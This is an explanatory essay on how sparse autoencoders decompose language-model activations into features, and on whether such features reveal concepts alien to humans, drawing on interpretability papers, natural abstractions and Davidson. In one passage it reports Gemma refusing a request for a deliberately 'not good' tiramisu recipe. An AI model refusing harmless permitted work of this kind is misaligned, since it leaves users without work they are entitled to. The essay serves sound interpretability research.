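# What sparse-autoencoder features show about alien concepts in language models

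## How a model's activity is broken into features

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word in a text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the network develops internal states that no engineer designed or labelled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those states represent. Since 2023, one of their most widely used tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a large learned set. Many features match something people have a word for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code.

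The extent of that match matters to anyone who wants to know what a model is aiming at. If the model uses concepts that people share, people can probably describe anything in it that functions as a goal and check the description against the model's behaviour. But a goal could depend on a distinction that people lack, and then the nearest description in ordinary words might hold in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. An SAE can learn millions of features that nobody chose in advance, so its features are a natural place to check how far the match extends. SAEs also make errors, and telling those errors apart from alien concepts requires some knowledge of how SAEs work.

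### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and sends that list through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. This design is called the transformer, and almost every current language model uses it.

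*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that communicate through one shared channel, the residual stream. The stream is a running list of numbers at each token position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes text.

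A layer consists of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so the position of a late "it" can hold information about a noun near the start of the sentence. The MLP is made up of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero), and adds its output to the stream through a second set of weights.

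The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. It has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the layers above. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect the 17th number to stand for anything in particular. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which made them the obvious place to start looking for features.

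### From neurons to directions

Some neurons in vision models have clear meanings, such as those that respond to curves or dog heads, but such neurons seemed rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study of vision models had already found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and a 2020 study found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Such findings led researchers to look for another unit of analysis, although newer evidence suggests that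 neurons may have clearer meanings than it seemed at the time.

Researchers settled on the direction as the unit. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the numbers. A neuron is the special case in which only one entry of the pattern is nonzero. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form popularized by *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), is that networks represent features of their input as directions. When several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so a feature can still be a complicated function of the text.

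Early support for the linear representation hypothesis came from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The pattern was less regular than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75 percent of such analogies on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one. The survey also describes a case directly relevant to alien concepts, in which researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello. They then looked for the state of the board in its activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a weighted sum of an activation's values. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to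 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece", defined relative to the player about to move, reached 99 percent. The model's distinction was easy to understand, but it wasn't the one researchers tried first, and they could easily have concluded from the first probes that the model had no linear code for the board.

The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples: some models arrange the days of the week on a circle, and others place numbers along a spiral when they add. In the weak version, some features are directions. This is well supported, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute. SAEs depend on an intermediate version, in which directions account for most of what an activation contains.

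A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent more things than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly shifts the readings for its neighbours. This is called interference. It stays low if each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because neighbours then seldom appear in the same input.

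Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They built tiny networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were nearly always active, a network kept only as many as it had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the network began to represent extra ones, using directions that were not all perpendicular. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Networks without a nonlinear function at the output never represented extra features, because they could not filter out the interference. Since the researchers had chosen the features themselves, they could confirm superposition in these networks, whereas in large language models it is still an inference.

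In principle, a layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. If any procedure can be used to read the features, classical results put the requirement at roughly *k* log(*m*/*k*). If each feature must be readable as a single weighted sum, which a neuron can compute in one step, they prove that roughly *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and that nearly as many are necessary. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of features active at once about doubles the required dimensions in the first case and about quadruples them in the second. Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that writes a feature into an activation can differ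 from the direction that best reads it out. A reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that write other features, and little else constrains it.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they are not proof of it. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

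### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers need a way to find that set. Probes cannot do this, because someone has to name a concept before training a probe for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this the main argument for SAEs. They say simpler methods often beat SAEs at detecting or amplifying a concept that is already specified, but an SAE can find concepts the researcher did not think to specify. Such a concept may be familiar once it is found, as "mine" and "yours" were in Othello.

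Write **x** for an activation with *d* numbers and *m* for the number of features to be learned, with *m* much larger than *d*. An SAE has two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

**f** = ReLU(E**x** + **b**)

The decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation:

**x′** = D**f** + **c**

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and **b** and **c** are learned offsets. The list **f** has *m* entries, nearly all of them zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and a dictionary feature is one such direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. An underlying feature, by contrast, is a unit the model itself uses, if such units exist, and a dictionary feature may or may not match one. To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, leave the model's own weights alone, and adjust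 E, D, **b** and **c** to reduce

loss = ‖**x** − **x′**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance measures the size of the reconstruction error, the vector **x** − **x′**. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, raises the loss for every active feature. Without this penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could copy its input and reveal nothing. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. An SAE could also lower the penalty by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its directions to compensate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

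The L1 penalty pushes every feature's strength towards zero, including those of features that ought to be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They use a top-k encoder, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, so training only has to minimise reconstruction error. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active features directly, which lets that number vary from token to token.

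Researchers use a network this simple, even though there are stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse sums, partly because of scale. Bricken and colleagues give another reason that matters more for interpretation. Exact recovery of sparse features from a compressed activation is computationally intractable in general, so the language model cannot be doing it either. A more powerful algorithm might therefore extract features that are present in the activation but that the model itself cannot recover. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the model's next layer could plausibly recover any feature the encoder finds.

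Three numbers describe a trained SAE. Dictionary size is *m*. The number of features active per token, which papers write as L0, is usually an average. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the reconstruction with a trivial guess, the average activation **μ**:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖**x** − **x′**‖²) / (mean of ‖**x** − **μ**‖²)

On the fraction of variance explained (FVE), a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average activation scores 0. FVE treats all variation alike, whether or not the model uses it, so researchers also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much its predictions worsen. The two tests can give different results. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 in SAEs for a small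 Qwen3 model barely changed FVE but generally improved the model's predictions.

High scores on all of these would still not show that the features are real. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping an entry for every possible activation, but it would have no structure. An SAE also doesn't name its features. A person or, more often now, another language model reads the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. Scoring these descriptions is a separate problem. The features available to describe depend partly on the text used. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) found that many of the 16,384 features in a map of a Google model concerned programming, and they suspect the training data is the reason.

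Transcoders and crosscoders are two relatives of the SAE that appear often in the literature. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for several layers together, so a single feature can represent something that persists across layers.

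There is a theoretical reason to expect a sparse dictionary to settle on reusable units. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would be economical until the person had to describe a tree standing alone, which would take "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would then be more efficient. Their theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums of some set of features and that those features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under those assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. Peng and colleagues compare this with the large overlap in what human languages have words for, and suggest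 that efficient sparse codes are under pressure towards shared concepts. The theorem itself shows only that different efficient dictionaries for the same activations will agree with one another, which would be equally true if the model's features were foreign to people.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example, worked by hand, shows what an SAE can get right while still leaving an error. Three directions of length 1, **d₁**, **d₂** and **d₃**, lie in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues identify this triangular arrangement as the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. The encoder reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then sets negative readings to zero. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120°, or −0.5.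 The decoder uses the same three directions, with no offsets.

Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are inactive. The activation is **d₁**, and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which reconstructs the activation exactly. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, provided only one is active at a time.

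Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The activation is **d₁** + **d₂**, which also has length 1. The encoder computes 0.5 for each of these features, the sum of 1 from the feature's own direction and −0.5 from the other's. It computes −1 for feature 3, which becomes 0. The encoder therefore identifies the right two features, but at half their strength, so the reconstruction is half the activation. The error is the other half, which has a quarter of the activation's squared length.

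The missing quarter consists of the two concepts the encoder had already found, not anything unfamiliar. The activation still contains the information needed to recover their full strengths. If strengths cannot be negative, 1, 1 and 0 is the combination with the smallest total that produces this activation, so a method that searched for the smallest total would find it. The error comes from reading the strengths in one step, and retraining the encoder would not fix it. For feature 1 to read 1 both when it is alone and when it occurs with either neighbour, the neighbours would have to contribute nothing to its reading. In a plane, that happens only if all the weights are zero, and then the encoder could not detect feature 1 either.

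The loss would lower FVE only slightly. If the three features are equally common, the average activation is zero because the three directions cancel. If nine in ten inputs contain one feature and the rest contain two, FVE is 1 − 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.975. If half the inputs contain two, FVE falls to 0.875, although the dictionary and the concepts have not changed. If all three features are active at strength 1, the activation itself is zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

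### From 512 neurons to millions of features

In the early 2010s, before SAEs were used on language models, researchers trained them directly on images and obtained features such as edges. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the turn towards language models to late 2023, after a period in which OpenAI and Anthropic had concentrated on individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on them. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Another group reported similar work on Pythia-70M, a small open model, at about the same time.

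It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied it to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The larger dictionaries had a bigger share of dead features, meaning features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2 percent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. They had reduced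 the share of dead features to 7 percent by changing the starting weights and the training loss.

Since then, much of the growth has been in the range of models and layers covered. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Producing them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) extended this to SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and He and colleagues at Alibaba added a collection for three Qwen3 models in June 2026. The dictionaries in everyday use are still much smaller than the largest ones. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models commit to an output language, used dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000 features, with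 hundreds active at a time.

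## What would make a concept alien

A dictionary with millions of features is bound to contain some that nobody can name at first glance. Whether any of them represents an alien concept depends on what "alien" means. The word has at least five senses here, and each needs its own test. An imaginary model that predicts recipe text can illustrate all five.

### Five senses of "alien"

Suppose one feature in the recipe model is active on "crack the eggs", "add the salt" and "pour in the stock", but not on "turn down the heat", and nobody has labelled it. Someone who reads twenty of the passages where it is active will probably see that they are steps a cook can't undo. The concept was merely unlabelled. To test for this, one person describes what the passages have in common, and another uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in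 this weak sense. In their example, a researcher knows what surprise is but doesn't know beforehand that surprise in a headline predicts how many people will click on it.

Another feature is active on any ingredient that a recipe has listed but not yet used and that would spoil if left out overnight. English has no word for this, but one sentence can define it. Researchers can test for a concept of this kind by giving people the definition and checking whether their labels for new passages match the feature's activations. The lack of a word is weak evidence that a concept is alien, since people coin words only when they need them, as they did with "doomscrolling".

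Shifted boundaries are harder to notice. A feature might look like "dessert" because it is active on cakes, custards and ice cream, and that label might predict its activity well on recipes picked at random. But the feature might also be active on honey-glazed ham and never on a cheese board. Few random recipes are borderline, so to find the mismatch, people have to sort borderline dishes and researchers have to look for errors that follow a pattern. The mismatch is harmless for desserts, but a similar one in a concept such as "harm" could matter a great deal if one of the model's goals depended on that concept.

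A model can also combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar procedure. Suppose the recipe model has features for the width of the cake tin, the weight of the flour and the word "each", all of which people can describe accurately. To work out how many people a cake serves, a cook would estimate its size. The model makes a rough guess from the tin, raises it if "each" appears more than once, and ignores the flour. Testing the features one at a time would never reveal this, but asking people to predict the model's answers from the labelled features could, preferably on altered recipes. If an editor removes every "each" from a recipe that had several, someone who assumes the cook's method will expect the same answer, but the model's answer will drop.

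The last possibility is a concept that no human could grasp. Its feature might depend on hundreds of words throughout a recipe, in combinations that no shorter rule captures. Volunteers might study thousands of examples with feedback and still sort new recipes no better than chance, while a second neural network learns the distinction from the same examples. The network's success would show that the examples contained enough information. Teaching is the right test here, and a single volunteer learning the concept would prove that people can grasp it. But failure by every volunteer wouldn't prove that no one can, because a better teacher or a longer course might still succeed.

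In all of these tests, people must work without access to the model's activations. Otherwise they could run the SAE's encoder and sort every recipe exactly as the feature does, without learning anything about what it represents.

### Overlapping sets and new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. M − H contains the concepts that only the machine has. Their example is whatever pattern led the Go program AlphaGo to its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues consider the idea behind it still unexplained. A concept can leave M − H if people learn it, as chess grandmasters have done with concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero.

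Hewitt and colleagues treat their two sets as a simplification. They expect that almost any concept in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between its human and machine versions. If any difference disqualified a concept, the overlap would be almost empty and nearly everything in a model would count as alien. It is more useful to treat overlap as a matter of degree, measured by how often the two versions sort cases the same way.

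Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, much as chess players coined "fork" and "pin". One reason is that familiar labels encourage people to see what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Another reason is that a successful word has a useful level of detail. People would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little.

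To put this into practice, they add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train only that token's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent. Two of their three experiments taught human concepts to one of Google's Gemma models. In one, the model had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the number was only about 20 percent, whereas random guessing reaches 69 percent after 10. Adding a token for diversity made the guesses much more varied.

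Only the remaining experiment tried to carry a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each instruction, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the contrast between the best- and worst-scoring ones. Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good_M" ones, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" ones. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, Gemma refused, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. The word gives people some control over the model, but they learned little from this experiment about Gemma's standard of quality.

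Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that people already have all the words they need, because a long enough description can convey any concept. They accept that such a description may always be possible, but reply that it would be too clumsy to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could hardly form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". Given this concession, their argument mainly concerns concepts without short names and concepts with shifted boundaries, and it gives little support to the idea that some concepts are beyond human understanding.

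They also think the gap will probably widen as machines overtake people, rather than close by itself as models grow. They allow that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. They add that people still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple kinds of response, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and then asked the model, Gemma, to explain each word. They checked the explanations with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured how far the responses moved from Gemma's default towards the training examples. The words themselves closed 92 percent of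 that gap on average, and descriptions that another Google model, Gemini, compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire closed 83 percent. Some descriptions did much worse. The one for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", for example, closed only 32 percent of the gap, although the word itself closed all of it.

One result shows a familiar word with unfamiliar boundaries. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on a new word for single-sentence answers. When they asked it for synonyms, its list included "lack". They then used the prompt "Give me a lack answer", without the new word, and Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same prompt reduced Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4, even though only Gemma had been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" also shows a weakness in using one model to check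 descriptions written by another. The word passes the plug-in test because both models respond to it in the same odd way, but a person who read "lack" as a description would not have predicted short answers.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the world favours certain concepts, humans and machines should end up with many of the same ones. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides this idea into three claims, which he calls abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

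Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. When balls bounce around in a box, for example, chaos soon erases all trace of their original positions and speeds, leaving only their total energy, their number and the volume of the box. To test the claim more widely, Wentworth proposes simulating realistic systems in detail and measuring how much information is relevant at a distance.

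However, the summary could be very long, and the information that survives in it depends on how far away the observer is. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth responds that abstractability is an empirical claim about our universe, and that the success of science supports it. Billions of variables could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but controlling about a dozen is enough to get consistent results. The social sciences have no comparable record, though, and they study many of the concepts people care most about.

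Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, but people don't all use the same ones. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific keep track of a voyage by picturing a reference island off to one side and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists found the method hard to understand, and some thought the island was an emergency refuge, although navigators sometimes use an imaginary one. Since sailors with the same kind of brain and the same ocean can differ this much, a machine could differ more.

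Wentworth's response to cases like this is that needs and surroundings affect which natural concepts someone uses, but not which ones are available. People who have never seen snow lack the concept but can acquire it from a few examples. He also expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete, so that nothing lies arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree". Finding many language model features like a "dessert" feature that includes honey-glazed ham would count against this, provided the SAE had not created the odd boundaries itself. His response is more convincing for trees than for justice, a concept that probably depends a good deal on human instincts and history.

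Convergence means that many different minds and learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries. Much of the evidence comes from neural networks whose internal representations resemble one another. Critics point out that these networks learned from human photographs, writing and code, so the resemblance may come from the data rather than the world. This is a serious problem for the general claim, but it makes little difference to the prediction about language models, because learning from human text directly favors learning human concepts. There is less reason to expect human concepts in systems that learn mainly by trial and error, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself.

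A later theorem identifies which concepts are certain to translate. Two models of the world can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the observations with a hidden variable A, and Bob with a hidden variable B. Each hidden variable fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

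They show that Alice can be certain that A is a function of B, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when A also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that she can work out A from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Redundancy makes A part of the information that X₁ and X₂ share. All of that shared information passes through B, so B determines A. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice can be certain only if A is a function of each.

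Temperature is one example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one region by examining the other. Wentworth and Lorell also describe flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches will have the same majority of heads or tails. The majority is approximately redundant, so any variable that accounts for the link between the batches must approximately determine it. This doesn't hold for the exact bias, because neither batch reveals it exactly. If Alice has a concept of the exact bias, Bob may have no corresponding concept.

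For some pairs of observables, no variable comes close to satisfying both of the theorem's conditions. A concept that fails them may still be translatable, because Bob may happen to have it. For a concept that meets them, the theorem establishes only that some function maps B to A. That function could be too complicated for anyone to compute, which would make the concept alien in practice even though it is translatable in principle.

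### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

The philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that translation between minds cannot fail completely. A conceptual scheme is supposedly a way of organising experience that might differ between cultures or species. Davidson links schemes to languages, so two groups have different schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences were largely true but that nobody could translate.

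Davidson argues that the idea of a conceptual scheme that cannot be translated into ours has no meaning. He considers two things a scheme might do: organise the world or fit the evidence. Only something with parts can be organised, as one organises a closet by arranging the clothes in it, and a language that sorted and distinguished familiar objects would share enough concepts with ours for translation to begin. As for fitting the evidence, Davidson holds that saying a set of sentences fits all possible evidence adds nothing to saying that the sentences are true. That leaves the idea of a language that is true but untranslatable. To assess it, he uses the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to produce, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement is a translation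 of the German sentence. Davidson concludes that people have no grasp of what it would be for foreign sentences to be true apart from the possibility of translating them.

Davidson has a separate argument about partial failure. Working out what a speaker means requires assumptions about what the speaker believes, and vice versa. An interpreter must therefore start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The interpreter can identify disagreements only against that background of agreement. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a companion calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but a yawl's rear mast is further back. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. Davidson sees no general principle that would settle whether such differences lie in people's beliefs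 or in their concepts.

On this view, translation can still fail locally, and an interpreter can find where it does. But there is no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different opinion. The recipe model may have an odd concept of dessert, or it may have the ordinary concept and a false belief about ham. Either account is enough to predict how the model will treat ham.

Davidson's argument also concerns whole languages, and features are not sentences that could be true or false. Much of what a language model does already passes his test, because the model converses in ordinary English, but that doesn't mean every internal state has a translation. Thomas Nagel raised a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagined people whose minds never developed beyond the age of nine. They could speak and reason but could never understand general relativity,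 though the theory would still be meaningful. Adults might likewise be unable to understand some of the concepts of a more capable being. Nagel's imagined people share most of their language with everyone else, so translation would fail only in part. Even if Davidson is right that a completely alien mind makes no sense, a largely familiar mind could have individual concepts that no human could grasp.

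### Holism and the neighbours of a feature

Davidson's interpreter has to work on many sentences together, because the meaning of each depends on the others. Meaning holism is the view that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words in the language. The opposing view, atomism, is that each word has its meaning independently. If holism applies to features, a feature's meaning depends partly on the features and words around it, and a label that describes the feature in isolation could leave out something important.

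Language models seem to fit holism well, because they place words with similar uses close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to theories of this kind that two words can be close together in one space and far apart in another, and nothing seems to determine which space gives the right measure of similarity. Defenders answer that only a word's neighbours matter, so two models treat "king" alike to the extent that the same words lie nearest to it in both.

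In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether SAE features undermine this picture. If the activation for "king" is a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", perhaps the word's meaning comes from those parts and not from its neighbours, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. An SAE's ability to rebuild activations from features isn't enough to establish this view. Someone could print every English word on a separate sheet, cut each sheet into ten columns and find that the same column appears in many words. The columns would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

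One of Grindrod's examples is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, run through the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Four features contribute noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one for verbs connected with the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all the meaning and is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample from a Gemma dictionary includes features for salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and a keyword in computer code, which are too specific to be the elements from which other meanings are built. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse, because separate features for red and for circles can be replaced by a single feature for red circles.

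On this basis, Grindrod rejects the feature composition view and treats features as something like extra words, each with its own place in the network of similarities. The evidence is a handful of examples, and Grindrod admits picking one of them for its clarity, but they show that a feature with a clear label need not be a basic unit of meaning.

Grindrod's version of holism also needs features to be countable, since a network has to consist of separate items. But features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that, intuitively, no meaningful feature lies halfway between salt and air conditioning. This reply may be reasonable for human language, but it is much weaker for a model that may have alien concepts, because such concepts would violate people's intuitions about which meanings are possible.

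Holism also suggests looking for shifted boundaries by checking which features lie near a given one. In the recipe model, the "dessert" feature might lie close to features for glazing and festive meals, and far from any related to cheese. Those neighbours would be a sign of the odd boundary before anyone had tested the feature on ham.

### When a missing label counts as evidence

Most reasons for a missing label have nothing to do with alien concepts. Nobody may have looked at the feature, or the person or model describing it may have seen too few examples. The SAE may also cause the problem, for example through feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Grindrod gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for the name "Lily" and another for women's names other than "Lily". No person sorts names that way, but the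 language model may not either. Researchers can also start with the wrong labels, as they did with "black" and "white" in Othello.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 feature in 100 stands for a foreign concept, and that a labelling method always fails on foreign concepts and on 20 percent of familiar ones. After one failure, the chance that the concept is foreign is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or about 5 percent. If a second method with the same failure rate but unrelated weaknesses also fails, the chance rises to about 20 percent, and a third such failure raises it to about 56 percent. If the later methods fail on the same features as the first, the chance stays at about 5 percent. Failure to label a feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is foreign unless better tools and more effort have also failed.

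## What it means to call a feature interpretable

A label that seems to fit needs as much checking as a missing label, because researchers use "interpretable" for claims of very different strength. Suppose someone describes a feature in the recipe model as "steps a cook can't undo". The weakest claim is that this description predicts when the feature is active. A stronger claim is that it also predicts what happens when someone changes the feature. For example, the model might stop writing warnings such as "taste before you salt" when the feature is switched off. The strongest claim is that the description states the feature's role in the computation, meaning what the feature takes from earlier layers and how later layers use it to produce those warnings. Most published scores test only whether a description predicts activity.

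### Predicting when a feature is active

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any metric. In their study of a one-layer transformer, one team member rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Each sample came from a narrow range of activation strengths, because a neuron that looks interpretable at its strongest activations can respond to unrelated text at weaker ones. Samples scored higher when the annotator had a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text and the tokens the feature or neuron made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The median feature sample scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. They had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because these were never or almost never active.

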